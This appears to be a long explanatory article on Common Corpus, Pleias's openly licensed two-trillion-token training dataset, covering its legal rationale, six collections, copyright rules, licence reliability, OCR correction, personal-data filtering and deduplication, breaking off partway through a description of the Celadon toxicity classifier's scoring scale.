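# Common Corpus: Pierre-Carl Langlais's two-trillion-token open training dataset and the paper that documents it

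## Why Common Corpus was built and how it reached two trillion tokens

Common Corpus is a free collection of about two trillion tokens of text for training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its makers say it contains only texts that are out of copyright or carry a licence allowing reuse. The Paris company Pleias assembled it and distributes it through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Pierre-Carl Langlais, who coordinated the work, is a digital humanities researcher, Wikipedia contributor and open-science advocate, according to Open Future's *Common Corpus* (2024), a write-up of one of Langlais's talks. According to AI World's *Scaling AI responsibly* (2025), Langlais, Ivan Yamshchikov and Anastasia Stasenko founded Pleias in 2024.

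A token is the unit of text a language model reads, a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, determines where each token begins and ends. Pleias uses its own tokenizer, which splits the collection's 1.09 trillion words into 2.00 trillion tokens.

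Most developers take the bulk of their pre-training text from web crawls, which software gathers automatically from websites, usually without reliable licence information. Common Crawl is the main public archive of this kind. Pleias instead collected public domain works, whose copyright has expired or never applied, and openly licensed works, which the rightholder allows anyone to reuse, sometimes on conditions such as naming the author. In *Announcing Common Corpus*, Stasenko and Langlais say that open data must be both accessible and licensed for use.

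The main account of the collection is a paper, *Common Corpus*, which has two versions. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues published the first in June 2025 and gave an oral presentation of the revised version at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The case for open training data

Langlais begins his argument with AI companies' claim, made in their own defence, that nobody can train a good language model without copyrighted text. In March 2024, Pleias promised in *Releasing Common Corpus* to show that it could be done, "contrary to what most large AI companies claim". By November, the company wrote in *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* that it was "proving otherwise".

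A dataset alone can't prove this, because the test is how well models trained on it perform. The November post also conceded that all the open datasets together held too little text for models much larger than a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the 2026 version of the paper, Langlais and colleagues still describe Common Corpus as large enough only for small models. They put the training data of DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Open Future's *Common Corpus public domain data set released* (2024) also pointed out that a collection of out-of-copyright works lacks contemporary information. Pleias later added recent scientific papers, code and government documents, which partly answers that objection.

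Pleias's ambition now sounds more modest, and it is much easier to defend than the original claim. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed people from seven AI and data projects, including Pleias, for *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*. They report that the company wants to prove that developers can build a usable model entirely in the open, though one weaker than its proprietary rivals.

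The second part of the argument is that research requires access to the training text. Outsiders need it to check whether a model has seen the answers to a test or what abusive material it learned from, and to repeat the training run. They can do none of this if the developer cannot lawfully share the text. In *Rethinking AI infrastructure after the synthetic turn*, a set of slides from December, Langlais (2025) calls the result a "tragedy of the commons", in which closed laboratories escape trouble by keeping their sources obscure, while open projects publish theirs and then have to take them down.

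Both versions of the paper list the same four withdrawals. Books3, a collection of books that many developers had used for training, went offline in 2023 after a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright holders demand that hosts remove material. MATH, a widely used benchmark of mathematics problems, was also removed from Hugging Face after a DMCA notice. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew it to avoid a legal dispute after complaints about its training data, the Dutch Gigacorpus. LAION, a dataset for training image models, was taken down in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and returned in August 2024 with the suspected material removed.

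In each case, earlier work became impossible to repeat, at least for a time. LAION's maintainers withdrew it over criminal content, which a licence check would not necessarily have caught, so it is weak evidence about copyright and supports careful inspection of sources more than open licensing. The other three cases fit the argument well. GEITje also shows that a dispute over data can force the withdrawal of a model trained on it.

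Langlais considers Europe the hardest place to do this work. It has no equivalent of American fair use, and its text mining exception allows people to analyse works but not to release the resulting dataset. According to the December 2025 slides, most projects that aim to publish everything depend on Hugging Face being hosted in the United States.

There were also economic reasons to build Common Corpus. In the April 2024 talk that Open Future wrote up, Langlais warned that lawsuits would push AI companies into licensing deals that only the largest firms could afford, such as Google's with Reddit and OpenAI's with *Le Monde*. Langlais told Euronews that a shared corpus would encourage competition and give its users a common interest in improving it. Pleias also sells models to industries with strict compliance rules, and documented sources are part of what it offers them. One of its staff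 described open data to Drabczyk and Tarkowski as a hedge: "I'm pretty sure the laws will change, one way or another." Probably few others share the concern, as Langlais wrote on a 2025 slide headed "Reality hit" that "Most people don't care (even regulators)".

### Is training on copyrighted text lawful?

Developers who train on copyrighted text argue that fair use protects them. This US doctrine permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent, and a use has a better claim if it is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose. Developers say training qualifies because a model learns from a newspaper article to do something other than republish it. If they are right, nobody needs a copyright-free corpus to train a model lawfully in the United States. The *New York Times* disputes the argument in the suit it brought against OpenAI in December 2023. In March 2026, Techdirt's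 *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* described the law as uncertain because courts had decided only a few cases about training on copyrighted material and many more were pending.

European law has two specific exceptions, both in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market:

- Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions mine works to which they have lawful access, for scientific research. They may also keep copies, for instance to verify results.
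- Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out.

Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that Article 4 authorises training wherever there is no valid opt-out, even if training involves temporary copies. On that reading, European developers can lawfully use a great deal of copyrighted text. Most of the projects that Drabczyk and Tarkowski studied rely on the exceptions; only Pleias and the Dutch project GPT-NL avoid them. The others are not very confident in their legal position, though. PLLUM, a Polish consortium made up entirely of research institutions, could have claimed Article 3 but chose the more restrictive Article 4 because it wanted businesses to be able to use its model. The German consortium SOOFI began under Article 3 and moved to Article 4 for similar reasons.

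Permission to train on data is separate from permission to publish it, and Langlais's argument depends mostly on permission to publish. A court could find that training is transformative, or that Article 4 covers it, and a developer might still have no right to post the underlying books and articles for download. The dataset contains the works themselves, so the argument that training is transformative applies poorly to publishing it. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that trains only on web crawls and synthetic text derived from them, makes a similar distinction about its own work. It assumes that Article 3 covers training and finds the law most ambiguous on sharing and keeping the data.

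Campaigners for reform also treat republication as a gap in the law. Drabczyk and Tarkowski want a statutory right to share data for scientific research, and COMMUNIA (2026) recommends that the EU allow curated training datasets to be shared and republished for validation and peer review. Both would have good reason to cite an existing right if there were a clear one. But Langlais's version is probably a little too categorical, since Drabczyk and Tarkowski say the rules on data sharing are not harmonised across the EU, so they may differ between countries.

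Some critics of the European rules still want to use copyrighted text. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, complains that a fragmented legal environment holds European firms back. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that he proposes a levy on major AI companies to fund the cultural sector.

### From 500 billion words to two trillion tokens

The first release appeared in March 2024, on the 20th according to the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2024), in *Releasing Common Corpus*) and on the 19th according to an Open Future notice dated the 20th. It consisted of 500 billion words from cultural heritage collections, mostly old books and newspapers, including 180 billion in English, 110 billion in French and 30 billion in German. Pleias said this was only an initial part of what it had gathered, and attributed the delay partly to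 the slow work of checking how long each copyright lasted.

That figure is in words, so the later growth looks larger than it was. By the paper's count, the heritage collection has 549.6 billion words and 886.0 billion tokens, or about 1.6 tokens per word. At that rate, the March release already held around 800 billion tokens.

On 13 November 2024 Pleias released 2,003,039,184,047 tokens in five collections, after adding government documents, code, scientific papers and web text under open licences. On the dataset's Hugging Face card, *Common Corpus*, the company counts this as the first version and leaves out the March release. A second version followed within three months, with 1,998,647,168,282 tokens according to *PleIAs/common_corpus*, a jmason.ie blog post of 11 February 2025. The paper gives the same total and describes the collection as it was before Pleias enlarged it in 2026.

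| Collection | November 2024 (billion tokens) | Paper (billion tokens) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open Culture | 926.5 | 886.0 | −40.6 |
| Open Government | 388.0 | 407.1 | +19.1 |
| Open Code | 334.7 | 283.2 | −51.4 |
| Open Science | 221.8 | 281.2 | +59.4 |
| Open Web | 132.1 | 73.2 | −58.9 |
| Open Semantic | none | 68.0 | +68.0 |
| **Total** | **2,003.0** | **1,998.6** | **−4.4** |

The total fell by only 0.2%, but the mixture changed substantially. A new collection, Open Semantic, consists of statements from Wikidata, the Wikimedia movement's database of facts, rewritten as plain text. Open Science grew by 27% because Pleias added large sets of openly licensed papers. Open Web lost 45% of its tokens and Open Code (called OpenSource in the November release) lost 15%. Open Culture shrank slightly, even though Pleias reports adding more text from Wikisource and Project Gutenberg,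 two free online libraries.

On the card, Pleias explains what it added but not what it cut. In November the company described Open Web as Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts and "other websites" with permissive licences, such as the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. In the second version it names only Wikipedia, YouTube and Stack Exchange, so some smaller sites may have been removed. The quality filter for code doesn't account for the drop in that collection, because the card describes the same filter in both versions, which kept the best-rated 80% of files. The card's figure for Open Government is 486 million tokens lower than the paper's, and only the paper's figure makes the six collections add up to the stated total.

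For auditing the data, the change in record-keeping matters more than these numbers. The card for the November release lists an identifier, a file name, the text and some technical fields for each document, but no licence. The second version adds fields for licence, date, title, creator and language, filled in where Pleias had the information. Users can now select only public-domain works, or exclude documents under licences whose conditions are inconvenient. The November announcement advertised "provenance information", but the fields listed on the card at the time offered no direct way to filter by licence.

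### Backers

French public bodies supported the project from the start. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, backed it through LANGU:IA, a small start-up inside the government, to prepare for the services of ALT-EDIC, a planned European alliance for language technologies. Pleias also had time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, says Common Corpus was developed on it.

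The private and non-profit supporters changed over time. In March 2024 Pleias named Hugging Face, Occiglot, EleutherAI and Nomic AI as supporters. In November it credited the chip maker Nvidia's start-up programme, the cloud company Nebius, Tracto AI and the AI Alliance, a coalition of industry and research groups. AI Alliance's *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training* presented the release as part of the coalition's Open Trusted Data Initiative. Wikimedia Enterprise helped with the Wikipedia text. The acknowledgements of the second version no longer mention Nvidia or Nebius. There Pleias credits Wikimedia Germany for help with Wikidata, includes Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, among the supporters, and describes the corpus as an in-kind contribution to Current AI, an initiative for public-interest AI. The 2026 version of the paper adds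 the French cloud provider Scaleway.

### What changed between the two versions of the paper

The June 2025 version covers the legal argument, the four withdrawals, the token counts by collection and the dataset's impact, and has an appendix listing the dates of the project's releases from May 2023 to February 2025. The authors removed the impact section in the 2026 version, and the first appendix is now a statement about their use of language models in preparing the paper.

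The 2026 paper adds a short paragraph on deduplication, the removal of repeated texts. It also evaluates two models trained on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, against other models of similar size, and uses the benchmark scores to show that the dataset is worth having. The 2025 paper had relied on other people's use of the dataset to show this.

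## What the six collections contain and how their legal status was checked

Each collection in Common Corpus has its own sources and criteria for inclusion. Open Culture and most of Open Government consist of texts that Pleias considers free of copyright. The other four depend on permissions that researchers, programmers, video uploaders and volunteers gave when they published their work.

### The six collections

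Open Government holds 407 billion tokens of legal, financial and administrative documents. In both versions of their paper, Langlais and colleagues attribute 200.5 billion of them, about half, to the United States Patent and Trademark Office's "actions" from 2019 to 2022. An office action is an examiner's formal letter to an applicant, so a tenth of the whole corpus is official correspondence from those four years. European Union law and publications supply another 97 billion tokens, American court records 36 billion and French administrative websites 25 billion. Smaller sets come from financial regulators, the World Trade Organization and the United Nations.

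The selection rule here is official publication. This works well for American federal documents, because text by federal employees has no copyright, but less well where an official archive also stores private writing. According to the 2025 version, the set from CourtListener, a free archive of American court records, includes federal filings. Private lawyers write many of these. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar open dataset that also draws on CourtListener but includes only its public domain texts.

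The documentation also has gaps. The 2025 version describes the EUR-Lex set of EU legislation as 57,000 documents in 24 languages but lists it at 65 billion tokens. That is more than a million tokens per document, or about 47,000 per document in each language. The document count probably comes from the older academic dataset that Pleias built on.

Open Culture contains 886 billion tokens from books and newspapers that libraries have scanned. Its largest parts are 199 billion tokens of American newspapers from the Library of Congress, 174 billion of other English-language books and newspapers, and 111 billion of French newspapers and periodicals from Gallica, the digital library of the French National Library. The mixture depends on what libraries happened to digitize. In the 2026 version, for example, the Latin subset (27 billion tokens) is larger than the two Spanish subsets combined (23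 billion). Pleias selected these works by age.

For Open Science (281 billion tokens), Pleias relied on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works that records a licence and a link for each item. Pleias kept items labelled CC-BY, CC-BY-SA or public domain/CC0. CC0 is a waiver by which an author gives up all rights. OpenAlex supplied 192 billion tokens, and separate French, Spanish and German sets supplied another 71 billion.

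Open Code (283 billion tokens) comes from The Stack, a collection of source code from the hosting site GitHub. According to the 2025 version, Pleias removed data formats such as CSV and JSON by file extension, kept only files under permissive licences, and then applied quality filters. Java, JavaScript and Python make up the largest shares of the code. Every file links to its original on GitHub.

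Open Web (73 billion tokens) contains Wikipedia, Wikisource, Stack Exchange and transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos that their uploaders had marked CC-BY. Despite the collection's name, Pleias took none of it from general web crawls. AI Alliance's announcement wrongly described the videos as "public domain", since CC-BY leaves the copyright in place and requires users to credit the author.

Open Semantic (68 billion tokens) consists entirely of Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a property and a value, each with a code. In Langlais and colleagues' example, "Q41309 | P:27 | Q171150", the codes stand for Franz Liszt, "country of citizenship" and the Kingdom of Hungary. Pleias replaces each code with its label and gets "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". No language model rewrites the result as a sentence, so it has no verb. The available translations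 follow in consecutive blocks, which Langlais and colleagues hope will help a model learn how languages correspond.

### Languages, licences and metadata

According to the 2026 version, 1,138 billion tokens, or 57% of the corpus, are in the public domain. Open Culture and the American patent and court documents total 1,123 billion tokens, so they would account for nearly all of the public-domain text. A developer who wanted only that text would get old books, old newspapers and these American documents, but would lose the code, Wikipedia and most of the science. The other 861 billion tokens come under various permissions: CC-BY for most scientific papers and the YouTube transcripts, CC-BY-SA for Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, software licences for the code, and public reuse licences for many European documents.

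English is by far the most common language. The English subsets of Open Culture and the American patent and court documents together hold about 703 billion tokens, and nearly 85% of the documents in Open Science are in English, according to the 2025 version. French is second, with about 276 billion tokens in the subsets labelled French.

Each document has eleven fields: an identifier, the collection, the smaller set within it, the licence, date, title, creator, language, word count, token count and text. The 2026 version defines the creator as the institution that published, collected or curated the document, so there is no separate field for the author. Anyone rechecking a public-domain decision has to follow the identifier back to the library to find the author's name and date of death.

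Kandpal and colleagues objected in June 2025 that Common Corpus "does not retain full per-document licensing information across all sources". Pleias had added the licence field by February 2025. On the dataset card, as quoted by jmason.ie, it called detailed provenance for each document "a realistic objective". Both statements can be true because Pleias fills in the field only where it has the information.

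### When a book counts as public domain

In most countries copyright lasts for the author's life plus a fixed number of years, so the date on a title page rarely settles whether a book is free. The 2026 version sets out how Pleias decided for Open Culture:

- For authors who were not American, Pleias requires 70 years to have passed since the author's death. It took dates of death from the libraries and matched authors against a full copy of Wikidata.
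- For American authors, it requires 95 years since publication.
- For unknown authors, and for collective works such as newspapers, it accepts only publications from before 1884.
- A scan of a public-domain work creates no new rights.

The year 1884 comes from assuming that an author lived at most 70 years after publication, adding the 70 years of copyright protection after death, and counting back the total of 140 years from 2024. The paper's heading for this rule is "All publications after 1884", but "after" must be a mistake, since the same version describes the Spanish and Dutch collections as keeping only titles from before 1884.

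Langlais and colleagues cite Article 14 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive when discussing scans. That article covers only works of visual art, but a plain scan of a printed page is unlikely to qualify as an original work anyway.

Suppose that Jeanne Morel, an invented author, published the novel *Les Quais de Vaise* in 1910. Whether Pleias could include the novel in 2026 would depend on what Pleias knows about her.

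| What Pleias knows | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French, died in 1950 | Death plus 70 years | Included: protection ended in 2020 |
| French, died in 1960 | Death plus 70 years | Excluded until 2031 |
| American, died in 1960 | Publication plus 95 years | Included: the 95 years ended in 2005 |
| Nothing | Published before 1884 | Excluded |

None of these results would change if a library scanned the novel in 2010. The last row shows that the 1884 rule is cautious, because it excludes the book even if Morel in fact died in 1950. It could wrongly include a book only if the author lived for more than 70 years after publishing it.

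Under these rules, newspapers count as collective works and should stop at 1884, but in the 2026 version Langlais and colleagues describe three large newspaper sets that run much later.

The American set covers 1690 to 1963. As of 2026, issues published through 1930 are in the public domain under the 95-year rule. The status of later issues probably depends on a different rule, under which works published before 1964 lost protection after 28 years unless the owner renewed the copyright. Many newspaper publishers never did, and the set's 1963 end date matches that cutoff. Valid renewals may still protect some issues or syndicated stories within them.

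The German set runs from 1794 to 1957, and its legal status is more doubtful. EU law protects anonymous works for 70 years after publication, so in 2026 unsigned articles are in the public domain only if they were published by the end of 1955. Signed articles stay in copyright until 70 years after the journalist's death, and a reporter who was 30 in 1957 could easily have lived into this century.

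The set from Europeana, a portal for European heritage collections, extends to 1990. An ordinary newspaper article from that year is too recent to be out of copyright under any rule based on age, so using the latest issues would require the publishers' permission.

Together the three sets hold 239 billion tokens, 27% of Open Culture, though only their later issues are in question. The date ranges may also describe the sets as Pleias received them, since Langlais and colleagues say they filtered the material afterwards. Where Pleias knew the date, users can check this with the date field, and anyone who needs certainty can exclude the later years.

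### Whether the licences are reliable

A licence is valid only if the person who granted it owned the work. Kandpal and colleagues call it "license laundering" when someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. To avoid this, they included only sources where they were confident that the rightholder had supplied the licence information. They excluded OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, the transcript collection Pleias uses in Open Web.

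The exclusion of OpenAlex matters more, because OpenAlex provides 68% of Open Science and almost a tenth of the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues say it is known for inaccurate licence information. They cite Jahn's *Analysing and reclassifying open access information in OpenAlex* (2023), which found more than four million records with incompatible information, according to the summary on its host blog, Scholarly Communication Analytics. But the study is about open access, meaning whether a paper is free to read, and a paper can be free to read without an open licence. The study is therefore good evidence that OpenAlex contains many errors, but weaker evidence of how often a CC-BY label is wrong.

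Anyone can upload a television programme to YouTube and mark it CC-BY, even if they don't own it. To collect YouTube transcripts, Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material, which gave them 1.1 million videos. Pleias has almost twice as many, and Langlais and colleagues describe no comparable check of who owned them. The YouTube transcripts probably have the weakest licence evidence in Common Corpus, although the whole Open Web collection, which includes them, is under 4% of the tokens.

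Pleias was stricter about web pages than Kandpal and colleagues. According to the 2025 version, projects searching web crawls for Creative Commons licences have all struggled, because a licence logo may apply only to one photograph on the page. Pleias therefore left out pages found this way, though it hopes to add some once it can identify their licences better. Kandpal and colleagues included them after checking the 1,000 largest domains by hand.

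The two projects also differ on text written by language models. Kandpal and colleagues avoid it because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence. Pleias corrected some scanned pages with a model built on Meta's Llama 3. Where the model only repairs spelling, the text is still essentially the original. But according to the 2025 version, the model may rewrite badly damaged passages, and those would fail Kandpal and colleagues' stricter test.

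The 2025 version does offer users a remedy for flaws in the cleaning, since they can drop any collection they distrust. They can do the same when licences are doubtful. Kandpal and colleagues warn that their own dataset may also contain wrongly licensed material.

### What "any purpose" allows

In the 2026 version, Langlais and colleagues describe open data as usable for "any purpose". The phrase must allow conditions, since CC-BY requires users to name the author and CC-BY-SA also requires them to share adaptations on the same terms. It makes sense as used in the Open Definition, an Open Knowledge Foundation standard that Kandpal and colleagues follow. Under that standard, a licence may impose both of these requirements but may not forbid commercial use or adaptation.

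People who copy the dataset can meet these conditions, though crediting a scientific paper properly means following its identifier to find the author, since the creator field names an institution. How the conditions apply to training a model is much less clear. Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's output to the documents that influenced it is still a research problem, so a developer can credit the dataset but not the particular author whose work shaped an answer. It is also unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of CC-BY-SA text. KL3M, another open dataset, excludes CC-BY-SA text to avoid this problem, and as a result it contains almost nothing but government documents.

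### The EU AI Act

In its November 2024 announcement, Pleias wrote that Common Corpus "goes beyond compliance" with the EU AI Act. In March 2026, Techdirt repeated a line from the original press release that the corpus "exceeds the requirements of even the strictest regulations on AI training data". According to the February 2025 dataset card, the whole dataset meets the requirements of the Act's "Code of Conduct", but the Act actually provides for a code of practice, which was still a draft at the time. The 2026 version of the paper also describes the corpus as compliant with EU rules.

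Article 53 of the Act sets out the relevant duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Each provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs from text mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, following an official template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some other duties in the article but not from these.

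The EU AI Act's transparency rules apply to model providers, so a company that trains on Common Corpus still has to write a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It also has to cover any other data it used. Using the dataset doesn't exempt the company from these rules, although Indie Hackers wrote that models trained on Pleias's data should be "safe from" them.

Common Corpus can make both jobs much easier. A developer who has a valid licence or uses a public-domain text does not need the text-mining exception, so opt-outs matter far less. The licence and source fields contain more detail than a summary requires, so the claim to go further than the law on transparency is fair. The claim to comply with copyright rules depends on the licences and dates being correct, and it is weakest for the YouTube transcripts and the later European newspapers.

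### The open data paradox and version 2.5

A great deal of openly licensed text is hard to find online and largely missing from standard training datasets. Langlais and colleagues call this the open data paradox. Their main evidence, in the 2026 version of the paper, is a comparison with FineWeb, a popular dataset made from Common Crawl. They found that under 2% of pages were shared with FineWeb's top 1,000 domains.

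This supports the claim that the two datasets draw on different parts of the internet. It doesn't measure how much text they share, because the same document can appear on several sites, and FineWeb also includes many smaller domains.

The individual collections help explain the gap. Most items in OpenAlex are PDF files, and library scans are in catalogues that have to be downloaded in bulk. Wikidata is entirely open, but its downloads come in data-exchange formats that have to be converted before they are useful for training a language model. According to the 2025 version, the largest earlier attempt to convert it was a Google dataset of 15 million sentences, drawn only from English statements.

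In the 2025 version of the paper, Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that Common Corpus is far from covering all available open data and that its coverage of smaller languages is shallow. They planned to add African languages such as Swahili, Wolof and Bambara.

Pleias released version 2.5 in 2026 to correct the bias towards Europe and America. This version has 2,267,302,720,836 tokens, 269 billion (13%) more than the collection in the paper. Techdirt reports major additions from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, India, Africa and South-East Asia.

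The correction may be smaller than that list suggests. Techdirt also names the eight languages with more than 10 billion tokens each in the new version: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Greek and Latin. If this second list is current, Chinese, Japanese and Korean each have less text than Latin, and much of the growth must have gone to languages that were already well represented. But it may be left over from an earlier version, in which case the new balance could be considerably better.

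## How the texts were corrected, deduplicated and filtered

About 44% of Common Corpus is scanned books and newspapers. Libraries turn page images into text by optical character recognition (OCR), which makes mistakes, especially on old type and damaged paper. These mistakes were among the main criticisms of the first release in March 2024. A month later, Pleias acknowledged in *Post-OCR-Correction* (2024) that the texts often had at least one error every ten words. Some errors are hard to spot because OCR software tends to produce words that are common today, so "interest" in a nineteenth-century book can come out as "internet".

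### From scanned page to corrected text

Pleias built four tools for scanned text, which Langlais and colleagues describe most fully in an appendix to the 2026 version of their paper. A newspaper page might first go through Segmentext, a model that labels each stretch of the raw text as a title, body text, a table, a date, an author's name, contact details or a page element such as a header or page number. It doesn't change the words. Because it uses only the text, it can recover some of the structure of a page whose layout the OCR software misread.

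OCRoscope then estimates how damaged the text is, without a correct transcription to compare it with. It relies on cld2, a program that identifies languages. On a long text, cld2 can recognise the language despite many errors, but on a few damaged words it often fails. OCRoscope uses this difference in three steps:

1. cld2 identifies the language of the whole text.
2. OCRoscope moves a seven-word window along the text, and cld2 identifies the language of each sequence.
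3. OCRoscope counts the sequences that cld2 assigns to another language or to none, and subtracts their share from 1.

Langlais and colleagues illustrate the quality score with a passage from the *Mercure français* of 25 January 1793, which reports unrest in Stockholm. The language detector cld2 identifies the passage as French with over 99% confidence, but it cannot identify the language of "n k M p v riote Thorild", a sequence of seven fragments. It fails on 41% of the sequences, so the quality score is 59%. The French National Library's estimate for the document is 85%.

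The library rates its scan more highly than OCRoscope does, but the two figures measure different things. The library estimates the share of valid words, while OCRoscope scores sequences, and one bad word can affect up to seven of them. If 15% of the words were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 68% of the sequences would contain at least one (1 − 0.85⁷). A failure rate of 41% is therefore compatible with the library's estimate. OCRoscope's score is most useful for ranking pages by damage, which Pleias needs to do when deciding which ones to correct or exclude.

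OCRerrcr finds individual errors. According to the 2026 version, Pleias trained this 400-million-parameter model on about 1,000 documents in which people had marked the mistakes. Given the phrase "passed irom her presence", it marks only "irom" and doesn't supply "from". It is more precise than OCRoscope, especially on lightly damaged pages, but too slow to be convenient for a very large collection.

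The last tool, OCRonos, rewrites the text. Pleias built it on Llama 3 8B. It joins split words, separates merged ones and replaces misread letters, so that "Theguaran tees offered cover death" becomes "The guarantees offered cover death".

### When correction becomes invention

A language model corrects a damaged passage by predicting what the passage probably said, so the result reads well even where it is wrong. In April 2024 Pleias showed this with a page from the *Omaha Bee* of 25 June 1890 about a fire in Nebraska. The correction recovers almost the whole story from text in which "Dollars" appeared as "DollurH". But it changed the time of the fire, which the OCR had garbled as "2M", to 2:30, and it changed "O. C. 1C. Lolgman" to "O. C. J. Longman", although "1C" looks more like a misread K. A reader could detect either change only by checking the scan.

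In another, much worse example, a model "corrected" an 1853 English page from New York into French. A Canadian trade report of more than 400 pages became a volume "de quatre heures et demie" (of four and a half hours) containing eight pages. Pleias said such language switching was very common in general-purpose models and much rarer in its own output, but advised against using the corrected text directly at that stage.

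In the 2026 version, Langlais and colleagues describe OCRonos as generally faithful to the source and trained to resist language switching, but say it sometimes repeats words and can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool" on badly degraded pages. The appendix illustrates its accuracy with one corrected passage, which is little evidence for a tool meant for hundreds of billions of tokens. In *Bootstrapping AI*, Backer and Hyman (2025) wrote that how well language models correct historical OCR "remains contested".

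There is also some doubt about which model did most of the correcting. In the November 2024 announcement, Pleias credited OCRonos-Vintage, a separate model with 124 million parameters that it had introduced that August in *The case for specialized pre-training* (2024). In an extract on the French site LaLIST, Pleias says it trained the model on 18 billion tokens and was running it on a heritage collection of more than 700 billion.

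Its size makes that plausible. The model card, Pleias' *OCRonos-Vintage*, gives a speed of over 10,000 tokens a second. At that speed, 700 billion tokens would take about 19,000 hours to process, which is manageable for a cluster. But the card compares the model's quality with that of GPT-4 and the Llama-based OCRonos only for English-language archives, and Pleias tags the model as English. If Pleias also used it on the French and German newspapers, the results there may be considerably worse.

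A wrong hour in an old fire report hardly matters for pre-training, which benefits greatly from readable sentences, but it matters much more to a historian. Each record in Common Corpus holds one version of the text, and none of the record's eleven fields shows whether a model has corrected it.

### Personal data

Pleias uses Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to find personally identifiable information (PII) such as phone numbers and email addresses. Both versions of the paper report that Presidio with standard settings detected only 55–60% of texts containing phone numbers, because formats vary so much between countries. Pleias added its own patterns for these formats and raised the rate to 85%.

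Pleias then replaces the personal information it finds with realistic fictitious values. Deleting a phone number or replacing it with a label would be simpler, but a model trained on such text would have no examples of how phone numbers appear in sentences and might handle real documents badly.

At a detection rate of 85%, Pleias still misses 15 of every 100 texts with phone numbers, down from 40 to 45. It replaces the numbers it detects with realistic invented ones. If it had used a label instead, any remaining number would be an obvious mistake. Because a stranger can't tell a real number from an invented one, the owners of missed numbers have some protection, but an independent check is much harder.

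This is an improvement, but it doesn't support the strongest privacy claims. In the 2025 version, Langlais and colleagues state that they "remove personally identifiable information" from their datasets, and AI Alliance wrote of extensive steps to ensure compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In the November 2024 dataset card, Pleias says only that it "attempted" to remove personal information, which fits the evidence better. The 2025 version gives no detection rates for names, addresses or email addresses.

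The privacy risk varies by collection. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, so most of the old newspapers raise few problems. Court records, scientific papers and code are more likely to contain details of living people. Langlais and colleagues cite an analysis that found large numbers of IP addresses in The Stack, the source of Open Code.

### Duplicates

Developers remove repeated texts because a model trained on a passage many times is more likely to memorise it, and because copies make a dataset look larger than it is. In the 2026 version, Langlais and colleagues call duplication in Common Corpus "negligible". They rely on the metadata of PDF files and on sources that others had already deduplicated, and they report neither a duplication rate nor a test for duplicates. No outside group appears to have published a measurement either.

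Several pairs of sources may overlap. CourtListener and the Caselaw Access Project, a digitized collection of 6.8 million American cases from Harvard's law library, both contain court opinions. The Eurovoc set comes from the repository of the EU's Publications Office, which also labelled the documents in the EUR-Lex set. OpenAlex indexes many papers from the preprint server arXiv, and Pleias also collected arXiv papers directly. The overlap in each pair can't be much larger than the smaller set, so that set's token count in the 2026 version gives a rough upper limit.

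| Smaller set | Possible overlap with | Ceiling (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---:|
| Eurovoc | EUR-Lex | 31.6 |
| Caselaw Access Project | CourtListener | 13.8 |
| Library of Congress books | Other English-language books | 10.6 |
| arXiv | OpenAlex | 7.2 |
| **Total** | | **63.3** |

Even if all four smaller sets were complete duplicates, they would make up just 3.2% of the corpus, so "negligible" may be about right for these pairs in the corpus as a whole. It could still be badly wrong for someone training a model on European law, since Eurovoc supplies about a third of that material.

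Duplication is harder to assess in old books. The two largest English-language sets that include books hold a total of 256 billion tokens, and several libraries may have scanned the same popular novel. Each scan has different OCR errors, so a search for identical files would miss the copies. Looser methods compare short sequences of words, but they also work poorly on bad scans. If one word in ten had an error, only about 23% of seven-word sequences would be intact in both copies. Metadata could help if the libraries recorded titles and editions consistently, but they often don't.

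The 2026 version measures repetition in a sample of 300,000 documents, but only within each document, so this measurement would not reveal two copies of the same book.

### Old prejudice and the Celadon classifier

Much of Open Culture dates from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and some of it is openly racist or misogynistic. Existing toxicity classifiers, small models that score text for hateful or violent content, were of little use. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) tested one trained on web text and found that it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words like "army". Lists of banned words do no better. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

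Arnett and colleagues, most of them at Pleias, therefore built a classifier called Celadon. It scores each text on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence and abuse. On each dimension, a text gets one of four scores:

- **0:** it may mention stereotypes or violence, but doesn't promote them.
- **1:** it implies a prejudice or suggests violence indirectly.
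- **2:** it states a prejudice clearly, without aggression or any attempt to spread it.
- **3:** it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, or calls for violence.

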